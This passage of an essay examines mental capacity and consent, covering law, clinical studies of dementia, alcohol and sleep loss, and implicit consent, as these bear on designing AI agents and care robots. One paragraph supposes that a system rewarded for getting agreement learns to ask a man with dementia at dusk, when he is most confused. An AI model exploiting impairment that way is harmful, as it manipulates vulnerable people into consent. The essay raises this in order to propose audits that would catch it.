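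English courts usually apply the existing test to such cases and ask whether the illness prevents a patient from using or weighing information about food and weight. This avoids the need for a theory of the true self, though a judge may have to decide much the same thing in other terms. An AI system with years of a person's messages could notice that her values had suddenly changed, which is a decent reason to involve someone she trusts. It would be dangerous to let the system overrule her based on her earlier values. Those values are easier to predict, and she may have had good reasons to change them.

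### Supporting decisions instead of testing them

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, challenges the whole approach. It requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity, meaning the standing to make decisions that count in law, on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. States must also give them the support they need to exercise that capacity.

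The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this very strictly in 2014. It said that states may not remove legal capacity because of a deficit in mental capacity, however they measure it. It objected to tests of ability because authorities apply them mainly to disabled people, and because the tests assume an assessor can accurately judge what is happening in someone else's mind. It said states should replace decisions made *for* people with supported decision-making, in which someone the person trusts explains the options and helps her communicate her choice. If nobody can find out what she wants even then, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their own view of her interests.

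British Columbia has had a partial model of this since the 1990s. An adult there can appoint a representative for some decisions even if he couldn't make an ordinary contract. The legal factors are whether he communicates a wish to have a representative, shows preferences and feelings of approval or disapproval, and trusts the person he would appoint.

Critics think the committee went too far. Its interpretation isn't binding on states, and the convention's text doesn't mention tests of ability. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues warned in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that following the interpretation could leave people in a severe psychotic episode without treatment they badly need. It is hard to see what support would consist of for someone in that state, or for the man who thinks the ward is a ship. And if a supporter interprets a few gestures as agreement to sell a house, somebody has to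 be able to ask whether the man understood. This is a particular worry when the supporter is an AI system, because it might be explaining the choice on behalf of the company that wants the permission.

The two sides agree on supporting people to make their own decisions. English law requires all practicable steps to help a person decide, and a designer can adopt this duty whichever side is right about the test. The system would first try simpler words, pictures, a better time of day or help from a trusted friend, and would consider whether the person is unable to decide only if these failed.

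English law has also recently moved some way towards giving effect to the wishes of people who lack capacity. On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, a 2014 decision about when people in care are deprived of their liberty (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *AGNI resources*, 2026, by one of the barristers in the case). Since 2014, courts had assumed that anyone who lacked capacity to decide about her care couldn't validly consent to being confined for it. Government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), states that such a person can now give valid consent if she is conscious of her surroundings, has a basic level of understanding, and can express that she accepts the situation or is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, nobody may conclude that she has consented.

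Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) calls this "incapacitous consent". It counts only for the human right to liberty, so it wouldn't let the same woman consent to surgery. England therefore now has two thresholds for consent, and a person can meet the one for liberty without meeting the one for surgery.

The ruling gives more weight to what people want, but three charities that took part in the case called it "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. A person whom the law regards as confined without consent gets independent checks on her care, and she may lose them if her contentment counts as consent. A lower standard for consent gives people more say, but it also makes it easier for others to claim that they agreed. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI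 Response* (2026) reports that the government hasn't announced any plans to change the legislation, but has told practitioners to avoid "superficial or rushed assessments".

Courts have been cautious about finding such consent so far. One judge drew no conclusion about a woman in supported living because, in Weightmans' account, she had said different things to different people. Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) describes 18-year-old twins who didn't seem to object to their locked placement but understood too little about it to consent. *An Important Post-AGNI Decision* (2026), from the same law firm, describes BM, a 16-year-old boy with autism and a severe learning disability who lived behind locked doors with at least three staff. He thought of the place as home and liked his carers. The court decided on other grounds that he wasn't deprived of his liberty, but it wasn't satisfied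 that he understood the restrictions well enough to consent to them. A care robot could observe that a boy like BM is calm and friendly every evening without being able to tell whether he knows the door is locked.

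## How distress, intoxication, dementia and other states affect consent

Sweeney lists drunkenness, lack of sleep, depression, schizophrenia and dementia among the states that might mean someone isn't in their right mind. These states affect different abilities, and some wear off overnight while others last for years. Researchers have measured the effects of most of them, usually by explaining a treatment or study to people and then asking questions about it.

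People without a mental illness sometimes lack capacity too. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of treatment decisions, leaving out patients with severe mental illness. Only 2.8% of healthy older people lacked capacity, compared with 26% of inpatients on medical wards. Doctors recognised incapacity in just 42% of the patients who had it.

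### Dementia

Early dementia can leave most of the four abilities largely intact. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave the MacCAT-T interview to 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 30 people with no signs of dementia. After adjusting for age, sex and education, they found a significant difference only in understanding, where the patients averaged 5.08 points out of 6 and the others 5.50. Patients with more severe symptoms understood less. The study was too small to rule out modest differences in the other abilities, and it excluded patients with depression or an anxiety disorder.

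Other groups do much worse. *The Use of Mental Capacity and Mental Health Laws*, a review, describes an English study that included 40 older people with dementia. They were probably much more ill than Vossberg's patients. Only one could decide about treatment, but about a quarter could decide about going into hospital. Some could therefore make one decision but not the other, which is another reason not to record a person simply as lacking capacity.

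The ability to state a choice often outlasts the other abilities needed for consent. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, most of the people with Alzheimer's could say which treatment they wanted, but they scored less than half marks for understanding its risks and benefits and for comparing it with the alternatives. This is a problem for software because a stated choice is the easiest of the four abilities to record. A woman with dementia can clearly tell a robot "yes, do that" without understanding what she has agreed to.

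Doctors often use a short test of memory and orientation, the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is scored out of 30. Sessums and Zembrzuska calculated that a score below 20 multiplies the odds that someone lacks capacity by 6.3, and a score above 24 multiplies them by 0.14. For a typical medical inpatient, a low score would raise the chance of incapacity from 26% to about 69%, and a high score would lower it to about 5%. A score from 20 to 24 makes almost no difference, so the doctor has to assess whether the patient can make the particular decision.

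A diagnosis can also make people too quick to judge someone incapable. According to *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention*, when patients have mild to moderate dementia, their own doctors judge them incapable more often than outside researchers do. Many practitioners and carers still treat the diagnosis itself as proof of incapacity.

### Changes within a day

Some people with dementia can make a decision at one hour and not at another. The best-known pattern is "sundowning", in which a person becomes agitated or confused late in the day. Tiredness, dim light and unfamiliar surroundings can bring it on. *Circadian Rhythm Disturbances in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* reports that it usually occurs between about 4 pm and 11 pm and affects 12% to 25% of Alzheimer's patients. Estimates of how common it is range from 2.5% to 60% in *Potential Pathways for Circadian Dysfunction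 and Sundowning-Related Behavioral Aggression in Alzheimer's Disease*, partly because researchers define it so differently.

Dementia with Lewy bodies is less predictable. In *Characterization of symptoms and determinants of disease burden*, about three-quarters of patients showed some sign of fluctuating thinking on a screening questionnaire. Among these patients, 36% had changes more than once a day. Caregivers said that episodes lasted under five minutes in 36% and between five minutes and an hour in another 38%. One caregiver interviewed for *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances* described a man who could be "totally lucid" one day and confused for most of another.

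If someone with dementia reliably becomes more confused late in the day (sundowning), a care robot can raise important matters in the morning. With Lewy body dementia, there may be no reliably good time of day, and a person who passes a check at 10:00 may no longer pass it at 10:15. The robot would have to check again whenever it asks for consent to something important.

If a man with dementia is more confused at dusk and agrees to more then, a system rewarded for getting agreement could learn to ask him at dusk. It could learn this from a record of when he said yes, without any concept of dementia. Kumar's babysitter had the same kind of power over the child. An auditor could check for this by comparing the times of successful requests with the times when the person is usually most alert.

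### Alcohol

Heavy drinking can affect every ability that consent requires. Martel, Klein and colleagues (2018), in *A brief assessment of capacity to consent instrument*, gave ten questions about taking part in research to 415 drunk patients in an American emergency department. Their average blood alcohol was 227 mg per 100 ml, nearly three times the usual American driving limit of 80. Only 16 patients (3.9%) met the study's strict standard for capacity, which was to answer all ten questions correctly.

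That figure probably overstates the effect of alcohol. Only drunk patients took part, so the study doesn't show how many sober people in a noisy emergency department would have missed at least one question. Someone who answers nine questions correctly may also understand enough to make a simpler decision. The 16 who passed were still drunk, with an average alcohol level of 182 mg, compared with 229 mg for those who failed.

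Tolerance explains some of the overlap. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* notes that a person used to heavy drinking may still have capacity at a high blood alcohol level. At a low level, the same person may go into severe withdrawal and become delirious, which can impair their capacity more than the alcohol did. Judging capacity by a breath test could therefore be wrong in both cases.

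English criminal law doesn't use a fixed alcohol level either. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Bree* (2007). A 25-year-old man had sex with a 19-year-old student after they had been drinking heavily together and she had been repeatedly sick. He said she had agreed, while she said she hadn't wanted it but hadn't known how to stop it. The prosecution first argued that she had been too drunk to consent, but by the end of the trial it accepted that she had been able to consent and argued that she hadn't done so.

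A jury convicted him, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the trial judge hadn't properly explained to the jury how drunkenness affects capacity and consent. The court did not find that she had consented. For later cases, it explained that a person isn't consenting if drink has taken away her capacity to choose, but if she can still choose and agrees, her consent counts even if she has drunk a lot and might have refused when sober. The judges stressed that capacity "may evaporate well before a complainant becomes unconscious".

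They thought it unrealistic to draw up a grid linking capacity to how much someone had drunk, because people differ and the same person varies from day to day. The evidence in the case supports their view. An expert estimated the student's blood alcohol at 60 mg, below the driving limit, although he couldn't allow for her vomiting. A machine that used the driving limit as its test would have classed her as sober.

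The court also distinguished memory from consent, since a person may consent and later forget it. A gap in memory mostly affects how reliable she is as a witness. Such gaps are common. When Martel and colleagues interviewed 287 of their patients after they had sobered up, 63.4% didn't remember answering the questions. If a software agent acts on a drunk user's instruction, the user will often sincerely deny having given it, and a recording would prove that he spoke the words but not that he consented.

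*The Trouble with Drink* (2008) criticises the law for leaving capacity vague, and calls for clearer legislation and more detailed guidance for courts. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that a judge who had dealt fully with capacity didn't need to add the phrase "drunken consent is still consent", according to LCCSA's *R v Gael Tameu Kamki* (2014), a case summary from an association of London solicitors.

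The reasoning in *Bree* applies only partly to AI systems. A jury judges a past event and must be sure before it convicts, so doubt about the complainant's capacity helps the accused. An AI system must decide whether to act, and if it doubts the person's capacity, it can usually wait until morning.

### Pain, fear and grief

A heart attack is frightening and painful, and doctors may give the patient opiates. Treatment has to start within minutes, so researchers comparing treatments have to ask for consent in that time. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* describes two such trials, in which only 19% of 367 participants and 28% of 103 had read the information sheet. Among people who declined, the figures were 8% of 32 and 7% of 78. Some patients said that being asked preserved their dignity, while others thought it wrong to ask someone so ill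 to decide.

These figures don't measure capacity, because a patient who skips a leaflet may still have understood what the doctor told him. But they show that a signature given in an emergency is weak evidence of what the patient knows.

In some trials, researchers therefore ask for consent twice. In *Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a drug given during heart attacks, patients get a brief information sheet and sign a first form. Once they have recovered full capacity, researchers explain the trial in full and ask again. *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (Olsson, Ring and colleagues, 2020) describes a Swedish trial in which patients in the most urgent cases gave spoken consent in front of a witness before treatment, and written consent afterwards. The second consent can't authorise treatment that has already happened, for the reason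 Renzo gives about past acts, but it can authorise later steps such as further scans and the use of the patient's data.

Evidence about consent during childbirth seems to conflict. *Issues of informed consent for intrapartum trials* cites a survey by Jackson and colleagues, which found that 60 women in active labour without an epidural were as able to give informed consent as other patients. But in *Women's and midwives' views on the optimum process for informed consent*, none of the women who had joined a study during labour could later recall the information or the discussion. Epidurals didn't help much, because women who were no longer in pain were exhausted instead.

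Both findings could be right. A woman may understand a risk when she hears it and forget it by the next day, and English law requires her to retain the information only long enough to decide. But some women said they had never taken the information in. Women interviewed for *Patient perception of consent processes for epidural analgesia in induction of labour* also said they got information too late, when they were in too much pain to retain it. The Association of Anaesthetists recommends explaining pain relief early in pregnancy and again at the time, so that the second conversation is a reminder.

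Panic and grief are harder to study this way, since few researchers would give someone a questionnaire during a panic attack. Laboratory studies of stress give some indication of their effects. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 sets of results and found that stress made people's decisions slightly riskier and slightly less advantageous. But laboratory stress is mild, and typically comes from a task such as giving a speech to strangers.

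A panic attack usually peaks within minutes, but grief can last for months, and a widower can't postpone the funeral until he feels better. He may be able to decide both what music to play and whether to sell the house. If he asks a software agent to sell the house the day after his wife dies, the agent has good reason to ask whether he'd like to wait, but much less reason to conclude that he can't decide.

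### Depression and psychosis

*The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995) was the largest early comparison of psychiatric and other patients. It tested 75 people in hospital with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease, and matched each with a healthy person of similar age, sex, race, education and occupation. Only a minority in every group had significant impairments. Patients with schizophrenia or depression did worse at understanding, appreciation and reasoning, especially those with schizophrenia.

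Hospital doctors kept the researchers away from some of the most disturbed patients, which would make the results look too good. But most patients took the tests within days of admission, before medication could have had much effect, so many would have done better a few weeks later.

Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, brought together 11 later reviews, mainly about psychosis and bipolar disorder. The table gives their main figures, with Sessums and Zembrzuska's for comparison.

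| Group | Share without capacity | Studies reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric inpatients | 29% (median) | 37 |
| People with schizophrenia and related disorders | 52% | 40 |
| Patients in psychiatric settings | 45% | 35 |
| Patients in medical settings | 34% | 23 |
| Medical inpatients without severe mental illness | 26% | Part of 43 |
| Healthy older people | 2.8% | Part of 43 |

The 45% and 34% figures come from the same review, which found no statistically significant difference between them. The figures for psychiatric patients vary a lot because the studies used different tests, decisions and patients. Even by the highest estimate of incapacity, 48% of people with schizophrenia could make the decision, so a system that rejected their permission because of the diagnosis alone would be wrong about nearly half of them.

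Schizophrenia impairs understanding and appreciation most and the ability to state a choice least, much as Alzheimer's does. Inpatients differ from people without schizophrenia about twice as much as stable outpatients do. Among the 1,447 people in *Decision-making capacity for research participation among individuals in the CATIE schizophrenia trial*, those with better memory, attention and processing speed also scored better on understanding, appreciation and reasoning.

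Outpatients with depression can do very well on tests of their competence to consent. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* tested 26 women twice, about two months apart. Almost all scored well both times, and those with worse symptoms scored no lower. But this small group from a psychotherapy study can't represent everyone with depression, and good scores don't resolve Elliott's worry about patients who don't care what happens to them.

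### Lack of sleep

Experiments on sleep loss have measured attention and risk-taking more often than capacity to consent. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid compared the effects of sleep loss and alcohol by giving 40 people a computer test of hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as with a blood alcohol level of 50 mg per 100 ml, and after 24 hours, about as badly as with 100 mg.

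The effects of losing a little sleep each night add up. In a 2003 study, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited some of their 48 healthy volunteers to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, these volunteers' attention lapsed about as often as that of people who had gone one or two nights without sleep. They didn't feel nearly that tired, so an AI system can't rely on asking a user whether she has slept enough.

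In a 2006 study of judgment by William Killgore and colleagues, 34 volunteers played a card game after two nights without sleep. Some decks paid large prizes but lost money over time. The volunteers had learned to avoid those decks when rested, but without sleep they increasingly chose them. Someone in that condition might understand an investment and still give too little weight to the possible loss. Asking her only to repeat the facts would not reveal this problem in her reasoning.

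The tired man from earlier can still tell his robot to switch off the lamp, because he has no risk to weigh and can switch it back on.

### When to wait and when to help

Waiting is useful for some of these states and harmful for others.

| State | Usual length | Effect of waiting | Other ways to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panic | Minutes | Usually enough | A calm person nearby |
| Drunkenness | Hours | Usually enough, unless withdrawal follows | Ask again when sober |
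| Lack of sleep | A night or several | Usually enough | Leave risky decisions until later |
| Heart attack, labour | Hours | Often impossible | Explain in advance, ask again afterwards |
| Sundowning | Late afternoon and evening | Enough until morning | Good light, familiar surroundings |
| Psychosis | Often weeks | Helps if treatment works | Simpler information, repeated |
| Dementia as a whole | Years, getting worse | Harmful | Ask early, on a good day |

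Most adults clear roughly 15 to 20 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood each hour, so the average patient in Martel's study would need seven to ten hours to reach the driving limit. If an AI agent held that patient's instruction for one hour and then asked for confirmation, the patient would still be drunk.

A delay can also amount to a refusal. If a drunk man asks an AI assistant to book a hotel room at midnight and it tells him to try again in the morning, he may have nowhere to sleep that night. He could reasonably resent that more than a bad booking. Dementia reverses the usual advice to wait, because a woman who can choose her care home this spring may be unable to next year. If a cautious system kept putting off the conversation, she could lose the chance to decide.

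Simplifying and repeating information seems to help people with psychosis, according to Calcedo-Barba and colleagues. Results in dementia are mixed. Vossberg and colleagues showed half their Alzheimer's patients a brain scan, a diagram of how the drug works and the medicine in its box. Patients who saw these aids before the study had said they were helpful, but those who got them during the study did not score significantly better than those who didn't. The study had only about 15 patients in each half, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also cite earlier work in which illustrations confused older patients, and another study in which people with Alzheimer's understood more after hearing the information explained again. A designer who adds pictures to a consent screen should therefore test whether they improve users' understanding as well as whether users like them.

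### What a system could notice

An AI system might pick up spelling mistakes, a sudden change in tone, slurred speech, crying or an unsteady walk. Doctors and nurses can notice the same signs face to face, but they often misread them. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifty years of research on how well they recognise drunkenness. In a 1999 study of 462 injured patients, emergency staff missed 23% of the drunk patients and wrongly judged 26% of the sober ones to be drunk. In a 2023 study, staff wrongly judged 17% of sober patients to be drunk. Experience made no consistent difference to accuracy.

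Video may be closer to what a robot's camera would provide. In a 2017 experiment, emergency staff watched recordings of 12 volunteers and judged whether each was impaired. When the volunteers had drunk nothing, the staff wrongly judged them impaired 59% of the time. Signs of drunkenness can also be absent. In a study of patients with alcohol use disorder, about a fifth showed none even with a blood alcohol reading above 200 mg. Drinkers' own estimates aren't reliable either, since people at very high levels tend to underestimate how drunk they are.

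Checklists haven't solved the problem of judging intoxication. With one scale, staff who scored the same 30 patients agreed with each other almost perfectly, but their scores had almost no relation to the patients' blood alcohol. Developers often train a detector on experts' labels and check it against those labels, so it could agree with the experts nearly every time and be as wrong as they are. It would also copy their prejudices, such as those of staff in the 1999 study, who were more likely to misjudge patients who were young, male or dishevelled.

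*Bridging Gaps in Sundown Syndrome Research* reports that few studies have used wearable sensors directly on sundowning. It suggests combining regular questions or short games on a phone with measurements of the heart and skin, and cites a link between variation in heart rate and performance on tests of planning and self-control. A link across a group of people may help researchers choose what to measure, but a robot can't tell from it whether a particular man can follow a question about his bank account this afternoon.

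Language models have had more testing on signs of suicide risk than on capacity. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated each question's risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, and two always answered the safest, but they didn't reliably distinguish the levels in between. The dementia test and the judgments of drunkenness are also unreliable in intermediate cases, where a system most needs help.

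Models also miss signs that depend on connecting two facts. In another 2025 study, by Jared Moore and colleagues, researchers posing as someone who had just lost their job told chatbots about the loss and then asked about tall bridges in New York. One chatbot sold for therapy expressed sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% had conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania. With around 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The company warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement could alter the figures a lot. Clinicians it asked to judge how well its models had replied agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

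These figures concern danger, not the capacity to consent. A system that detects distress would flag a suicidal woman who may be quite able to decide who can read her email, but miss a cheerful man with dementia who may be unable to.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the state it detects is rare. Suppose 10,000 people are using household AI systems one evening and 200 of them (2%) are drunk. If the systems are as accurate as the emergency staff in the 1999 study, they flag 154 of the drunk users (77%) and 2,548 of the 9,800 sober ones (26%). The table compares these results with those of a much better detector, and with those of the original detector in an emergency department where 40% of patients are drunk.

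| Per 10,000 people | Homes, staff's accuracy | Homes, 5% error each way | Emergency department, staff's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | 200 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Drunk and flagged | 154 | 190 | 3,080 |
| Drunk and missed | 46 | 10 | 920 |
| Sober but flagged | 2,548 | 490 | 1,560 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 6% | 28% | 66% |

In homes, 94% of the first detector's alarms would be about sober people. For half of its alarms to be correct while detecting the same share of intoxicated users, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1.6% of sober users. The comparison with the emergency department also shows that a company can't test a detector in a hospital and quote the result to home users.

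The detector would raise more false alarms for some users than for others. A man whose speech is slurred by a stroke or cerebral palsy might set it off every evening. Smith and colleagues warn that neurological and psychiatric conditions can look like intoxication, and that doctors who confuse the two may delay treatment for a serious illness. At home, the man would have to prove he was sober before his robot would obey him, while most users would never notice the detector.

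Failing to notice impairment also does harm. If an agent transfers a delirious woman's savings, she may never get them back, and she may not be able to complain or know what happened. A false alarm that only leads the agent to ask "shall I do this now or tomorrow?" delays a sober user by a few seconds. If the agent instead locks her account or tells her daughter, it takes away her control or exposes something private on the basis of a guess. A designer might therefore accept many false alarms from a detector when the agent only asks a question, but hardly any from the same detector when the agent locks accounts or contacts relatives.

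### The price of watching

To detect unusual speech, a system has to compare it with how the person usually speaks, so it must also monitor him on ordinary days. It then holds a record of when he was drunk or crying. An insurer, an employer or the other side in a custody dispute might want that record, and the old man in the earlier example didn't want his insurer to hear what happened in his bedroom. People who know that a system checks for distress may also stop confiding in it, or learn to hide their distress by writing cheerfully.

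Monitoring needs permission, and the people it would protect may be the least able to give it. Someone with early dementia can agree to monitoring while he still understands what it involves, which is another reason to ask early. The EU's AI Act bans systems in workplaces and schools that infer people's emotions from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover homes, or agents that only read what their users type.

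A system can avoid much of this by checking only when an important decision comes up. It could ask the user to explain the decision back and say what would happen if they refused. This needs no record of past moods, and it tests the user's abilities directly instead of relying on outward signs that may have other causes. It would still make mistakes with people who are shy, annoyed or not fluent in the language. But it is practical even with very drunk people, since all 415 of Martel's patients finished the ten questions.

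## Inferring implicit consent from conduct and social norms

A cleaning robot waits outside a woman's study. If she says "come in", or gives a thumbs-up when it asks, she gives explicit consent. If she sees it waiting and holds the door open for it, she gives implicit consent, because people generally understand that gesture as permission to enter. If she is out and the robot goes in because it predicts that she wouldn't mind, she has conveyed nothing, and the robot is relying on presumed consent.

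People can give explicit consent without words. Philosophers usually call explicit consent "express" and implicit consent "tacit". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a raised hand as express consent, and describes tacit consent as an action or omission that involves no explicit undertaking but still amounts to a morally significant choice. The same gesture can be either, depending on what came before it. For example, opening the door is an answer if the robot has asked whether it may come in, but if nobody has asked, she may be opening it because she wants to leave.

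### How conduct conveys permission

Holding the door conveys permission only if several things are true, and each of them can fail.

| What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People in the house treat holding the door for the robot as letting it in | They prop that door open all summer for the breeze |
| She knows this, or others can fairly expect her to | She is a guest who has never met such a robot |
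| She could easily have done otherwise | The robot is blocking the doorway, so she can't shut the door |
| Nothing else in the situation cancels the signal | She is shaking her head |

The two middle rows are Bolinger's conditions for public signals of consent. She takes her account of signals from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A behaviour signals something if seeing it should make an observer more confident of that thing, and the signal is stronger the more confident the observer should become. Other information can cancel a signal. In parts of the American Midwest, for example, a siren means that a tornado has been sighted, unless it sounds at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, when the sirens are tested.

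The strength of a signal can change from one town to the next. Suppose a delivery robot learns in one town that customers who wave from the window are happy for it to leave their parcel with a neighbour. In that town, 20% of customers are happy with this, and 90% of them wave. Only 5% of the others wave, just to say hello. Out of 1,000 customers, 180 of those who wave are happy with it and 40 aren't, so a wave raises the probability that a customer is happy with it from 20% to 82%. The next town is the same except that people are friendlier, and 60% of the others wave. There, 180 of those who wave are happy with it and 480 aren't, so a wave raises the probability only to 27%. Customers in the second town also can't avoid giving the signal without being rude every time a robot passes.

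Even a strong correlation isn't a signal of consent if people don't know about it. The delivery company's data might show that 95% of customers with a blue front door are happy to have parcels left next door, but customers don't paint their doors blue to communicate this. If the robot relies on the blue door and is wrong, Bolinger would call this a "rational" error. The robot had good evidence, but the customer did nothing to induce the mistake, so the company owes her compensation. If she had carelessly used a well-known signal, the error would be "reasonable", and she would share responsibility for it. Machine learning finds many correlations like the blue door, so designers have to check whether the people concerned know about each one and can avoid it.

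Healey offers another reason for wanting consent to be public. He thinks consent is valuable partly because it lets two people share an understanding that each treats the other's permission as a limit on what they will do. They can't share that understanding if one of them has privately inferred the permission. A woman may also reasonably want to know that her robot enters her study because she let it in.

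### A visitor at the front door

US Supreme Court judges described a norm of this kind in detail in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013). In 2006, after an unverified tip, two detectives walked up to Joelis Jardines's house with a drug-sniffing dog. The dog explored the porch and sat down at the front door to signal that the smell was strongest there. The police used this to get a warrant and found marijuana plants inside. Whether the visit to the porch was a search under the US Constitution depended on whether the detectives had permission to go there to look for drugs. Jardines hadn't given it explicitly, so the judges asked whether he had given it implicitly.

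The US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that he hadn't. Custom allows a stranger to walk up the front path, knock, wait briefly, and leave unless someone invites him to stay. The majority remarked that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters manage this without detailed legal knowledge. As the dissenting judges pointed out, the custom also covers visitors many people would rather not see, such as pedlars. A homeowner therefore permits the knock even if he dislikes the visitor.

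The permission has limits of place, time and purpose. It covers the path and the door but not the garden. The visitor should knock promptly and not linger. The dissenting judges would also have ruled out visits after dark, because night visits alarm people. The majority approved of that reasoning but thought a stranger snooping around the porch would be alarming too. To illustrate the limit on purpose, the majority gave the example of a driver at a traffic stop who lets an officer check a tip that there is a body in the boot. That consent does not allow the officer to search the boot for drugs.

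The judges disagreed most about purpose. The dissenters thought that officers could gather evidence as long as they kept to the usual path. The majority replied that an officer may knock and talk to the owner in the hope of learning something, because anyone may knock and talk, but that nobody has permission to approach a house only to search it. The majority inferred the detectives' purpose from their behaviour, without needing to know their private thoughts. An observer could infer a robot's purpose in the same way.

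A delivery robot would be a harder case. It might deliver a parcel just as a human courier would, but record everything with its navigation cameras. The company could later search the footage for damaged roofs and sell the addresses to builders. A human courier can also see roofs, but can't remember every one in the city. The custom of letting visitors walk up to the door developed around people who forget most of what they see, so homeowners who leave their paths open probably aren't consenting to this use of the footage.

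A homeowner can withdraw the permission, but whether the withdrawal counts depends on how others interpret it. In *United States v. Carloss* (2016), a federal appeals court held two to one that police could still knock at a house with several "No Trespassing" signs, one of them on the front door, with future Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch dissenting. A robot has little reason to follow the majority. It should give an owner's written refusal more weight than the general custom that visitors may knock.

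### Noise late at night

Sweeney's example of a norm, not making too much noise late at night, shows only a lack of permission. If a man starts drilling at midnight, his sleeping neighbour has done nothing that could convey a yes or a no. She hasn't permitted him to drill at noon either, but he doesn't need her permission then, because people who live close together have to put up with some daytime noise.

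| Situation | Does he need her permission? | Has she given it? |
|---|---|---|
| He drills at noon | No | No |
| He drills at midnight while she sleeps | Yes | No |
| He plays music at midnight at a party she has come to | Yes | Yes, implicitly |
| He plays music at midnight after she told him to go ahead | Yes | Yes, explicitly |

Norms determine both which acts need permission and what counts as giving it. Sweeney's example belongs in the middle column, while an example of implicit permission would need an entry in the last one. The difference matters most for acts that people have no norms about. A household robot might work out from vibrations in the wall how the woman next door walks and whether she is getting frail. No custom forbids this, because until recently nobody could do it. If a specification treated the lack of a prohibition as implicit permission, the robot could go ahead.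 But she has given no signal of permission, and the robot needs one if the information is hers to control.

### Silence and staying put

Silence can convey consent too. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes a company chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed to the change and have a duty to turn up on Tuesday. Simmons thinks their consent binds them just as a shouted "aye" would, and is tacit only in how they express it.

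He sets five conditions for this. The person must know that the situation calls for consent. There must be a definite period for objecting, and the person must know how to object. It must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely bad for the person. Board members' silence would not show consent if they could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed everyone who disagreed with him. But silence still counts as consent if a member merely feels nervous about speaking, or worries that the chairman might not give him a lift to the station.

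Simmons wanted these conditions so that he could test an old argument about why people must obey governments. John Locke argued in 1689 that anyone who has "any possession, or enjoyment, of any part of the dominions" of a government tacitly consents to its laws. This covered owning land, lodging in a house, travelling on a highway and, in the end, simply being in the country. The argument depends on a sign of consent that nearly everyone gives, because few people expressly agree to be governed. But Simmons points out that every government has people living under it, so if residence is consent, every government has the consent of the people it rules.

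In *Consent*, Miller quotes David Hume, who asked whether a poor peasant has a free choice to leave his country when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume argued that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, even though others carried him on while he was asleep and he would have to jump into the ocean to leave.

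The table applies Simmons's conditions to the board, to Locke's residents, and to a customer whose photo storage company emails her to say it will train AI on her pictures unless she objects by 1 March.

| Condition | Board member | Resident | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is at issue | Yes | Seldom | Only if she read the email |
| Has a set time to object and knows how | Yes | No | Only if she read the email |
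| Knows when the time is up | Yes | No | Only if she read the email |
| Can object fairly easily | Yes | No, he has to emigrate | Depends on the form |
| Won't suffer badly for objecting | Yes | Often no | No, if the company would delete her photos |

If she never opened the email, her silence isn't consent, however fair the procedure was. The company knows that many customers don't open such emails, and it may even know whether she opened this one.

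Simmons and Bolinger disagree about whether people can consent when they should have been paying attention but weren't. T. R. Edward varies the boardroom case so that one member has stopped listening. Simmons holds that nobody can consent unintentionally, so this member's silence isn't consent. Bolinger discusses a similar case, in which Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand, not realising that this places a bid. She thinks Adele has consented to the bid, since the others in the room need to rely on raised hands, but not if the auctioneer can see that she doesn't understand. By the same reasoning, the inattentive board member has consented unless the chairman has noticed that he isn't listening. Software can often detect that a user has scrolled past a notice in half a second, so even on Bolinger's more permissive view, the user's silence would rarely count as consent.

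### Pre-ticked boxes and continued use

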